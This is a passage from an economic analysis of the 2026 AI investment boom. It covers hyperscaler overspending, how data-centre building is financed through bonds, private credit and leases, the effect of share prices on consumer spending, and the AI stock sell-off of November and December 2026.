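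In the baseline calibration, companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. If that ratio held for the $720–740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026, about $240 billion of that spending would be excessive. When demand responds less to price, the ratio rises to about three.

Price matters because the industry has to find buyers for all the capacity it adds. *The State of the AI Economy* reports that each 10% cut in token prices raises usage by 12–18%. If that relationship holds for larger changes, the industry would have to cut prices by 36–48% to sell twice as much computing, and its revenue would rise by just 5–29%. Much of what one company gained from new data centres would then come from its rivals. This calculation leaves out the growth in demand that comes from better models.

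The model assumes that a few winners will take most of the market. So far customers switch easily between OpenAI and Anthropic, and open-weight models are only months behind. If that continues, winning may be worth less than the companies think. They would still overspend if they believed the payoff would be large, but they would be even less likely to earn the money back.

History offers some support for the warning. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* compares the boom with American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the dotcom years. Each began with a real breakthrough, attracted more capital than the returns could justify and ended in a recession. But people remember these booms partly because they ended badly, so these examples can't show how often such investment fails.

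### Who provides the money, and what they need to see

Companies can keep up the AI race only while someone funds it. At first the hyperscalers paid mostly out of their own cash flow, but at some companies this no longer covers the cost. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*).

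A company in this position may still report a large profit. But if its operations bring in $150 billion of cash and it spends $170 billion on equipment, it has to find the missing $20 billion now, from savings or lenders.

Borrowing has grown quickly. AI firms raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. The 2025 total was about 8% of all bonds issued by non-financial companies. AI's share of new bonds from borrowers with good credit ratings is nearly half, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*. Private credit to AI-related firms, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, grew from almost nothing in 2016 to $200 billion in 2025.

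These investors don't all depend on AI revenue to the same degree:

| Source of money | What has to happen for investors to get it back |
|---|---|
| A hyperscaler's own cash | AI earns a return, or shareholders accept that other businesses are paying for it |
| A hyperscaler's bonds | The company as a whole can pay, even if AI disappoints |
| Private credit to a smaller builder | Its customers keep renting, and someone refinances the loan when it falls due |
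| A developer's data centre, leased to a hyperscaler | The tenant stays long enough to cover the developer's debt |
| A cloud company's or chip maker's stake in an AI lab | The lab keeps growing and can pay for the computing it has promised to buy |

The BIS reports that developers increasingly build data centres and lease them to hyperscalers on long contracts with exit clauses. These leases are riskier than their length suggests, because the tenant can leave early. Suppose a developer borrows $8 billion at 7% and uses the rent to repay it in equal yearly payments over 15 years. If the tenant leaves after five years, the developer still owes about $6.2 billion and has to find another tenant for a building full of specialised power and cooling equipment. The hyperscaler avoids ten years of rent, and the developer's lenders bear much of the loss.

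The companies disclose little about such contracts, and the BIS sees a risk that borrowers have pledged the same asset to more than one lender. It also finds that direct lending funds, the main providers of private credit, have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. These loans are larger than the funds' other loans but have similar interest rates and lengths, which suggests that lenders may be charging too little for the risk.

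A fund can also run short of money before any borrower defaults. Some funds open to the public have already sold assets to repay investors who wanted to leave. Lichtenberg reports that Zhang Tao, the BIS's representative for Asia and the Pacific, told the South China Morning Post that a correction could unwind much faster than past banking crises because so much of the money comes through hedge funds and private credit.

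### From share prices to consumer spending

A fall in AI shares could reduce consumer spending even if AI replaced no workers. American households have more of their wealth in shares than they did in the late 1990s, and the value of those shares relative to their income has more than doubled since 2010. AI firms also grew from 24% of the total value of American listed companies in 2022 to 40% in 2025, so a 30% fall in AI shares alone would now lower the whole market by 12%.

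Bayraktar estimates that households spend about 1.6 cents a year out of each dollar of AI wealth. At that rate, a $10 trillion fall in the value of shares would cut consumption by roughly $160 billion a year, or 0.5% of American output. Consumption would fall by the same amount if two million workers who earned $100,000 a year and spent 80 cents of each dollar lost all their pay. The actual drop from a fall in shares would be somewhat smaller because foreigners own some of them, but it could be larger if the fall also made people afraid for their jobs.

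Weaker consumer spending would then reduce the money available for AI. Advertisers pay less when people buy less, and advertising provides much of the cash that Alphabet and Meta spend on data centres. Lower share prices also make it harder for AI labs to raise money by selling shares, and lenders usually charge companies more when stock markets fall. If data centre construction slowed as a result, it would add less to other companies' profits.

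### The sell-off of autumn 2026

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.52%, its biggest drop in 19 months, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell 9.26%, and shares in the chip makers AMD and Micron fell more than 17% each. The index closed at 24,315, about 12% below its October record (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026).

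The fall came two days after the midterm elections, in which many voters backed limits on data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the new US data centre capacity expected in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record.

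If governments restrict construction, chip makers sell less, but existing data centres face less competition and can charge more. If customers don't want enough AI, the whole industry suffers. Either worry could explain the November fall, so it is only weak evidence that investors had lost faith in AI revenue.

Later falls may have had more to do with revenue. The Nasdaq 100, which covers the exchange's largest non-financial companies, lost more than 4% on 25 November, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026) reports that Nvidia was down 7.36% during trading on 4 December as investors questioned whether AI sales could cover the cost of infrastructure. Journalists' explanations for a single day's trading are often guesses, though. The Nasdaq Composite ended 4 December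 at 24,187, according to the news agency Xinhua, only slightly lower than a month before.

So far the losses are too small to reduce consumer spending much. During trading on 5 November, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 were on course to lose more than $2 trillion of market value. If American consumption falls by 1.6 cents a year for each dollar lost, a $2 trillion loss would lower it by about $32 billion a year, or 0.1% of output.

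*Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) reports that Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers covered 169 investors managing $461 billion in November. A record 38% said companies were investing too much, and 52% expected a hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that the share of managers who named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to markets rose from 23% in October to 34% in November.

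HedgeCo Insights' *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that only 16% of fund managers wanted companies to increase their capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. 38% thought a credit event was most likely to start in hyperscalers' bonds, and 30% in private credit. That ranking is surprising, since a smaller builder with one or two tenants has far fewer resources to draw on than Amazon or Microsoft.

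The managers had become cautious but not frightened. The share of managers holding more technology stocks than their benchmark still exceeded the share holding fewer by 12 percentage points, down from 37 in October. They kept only 3.6% of their assets in cash, and just 3% predicted a recession. If the BIS is right about earlier booms, they seem complacent about the risk of recession.

It is too early to say whether the sell-off will change companies' plans. The four largest spenders' plans for 2026, which show a large increase in spending, date from their October results, before the worst of the falls. The year is nearly over, so any response would appear mainly in the plans for 2027, which these companies usually discuss when they report results in January and February.

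A cut by one company might not slow the race much. If one of the five companies in the $3 trillion contest dropped out, each of the other four would have a better chance of winning and raise its spending from $480 billion to about $560 billion. Total spending would fall by only 6%, from $2.4 trillion to $2.25 trillion. Total spending would fall much further if the cut convinced the others that the market was smaller than they had thought, or if lenders stopped financing all the companies at once.
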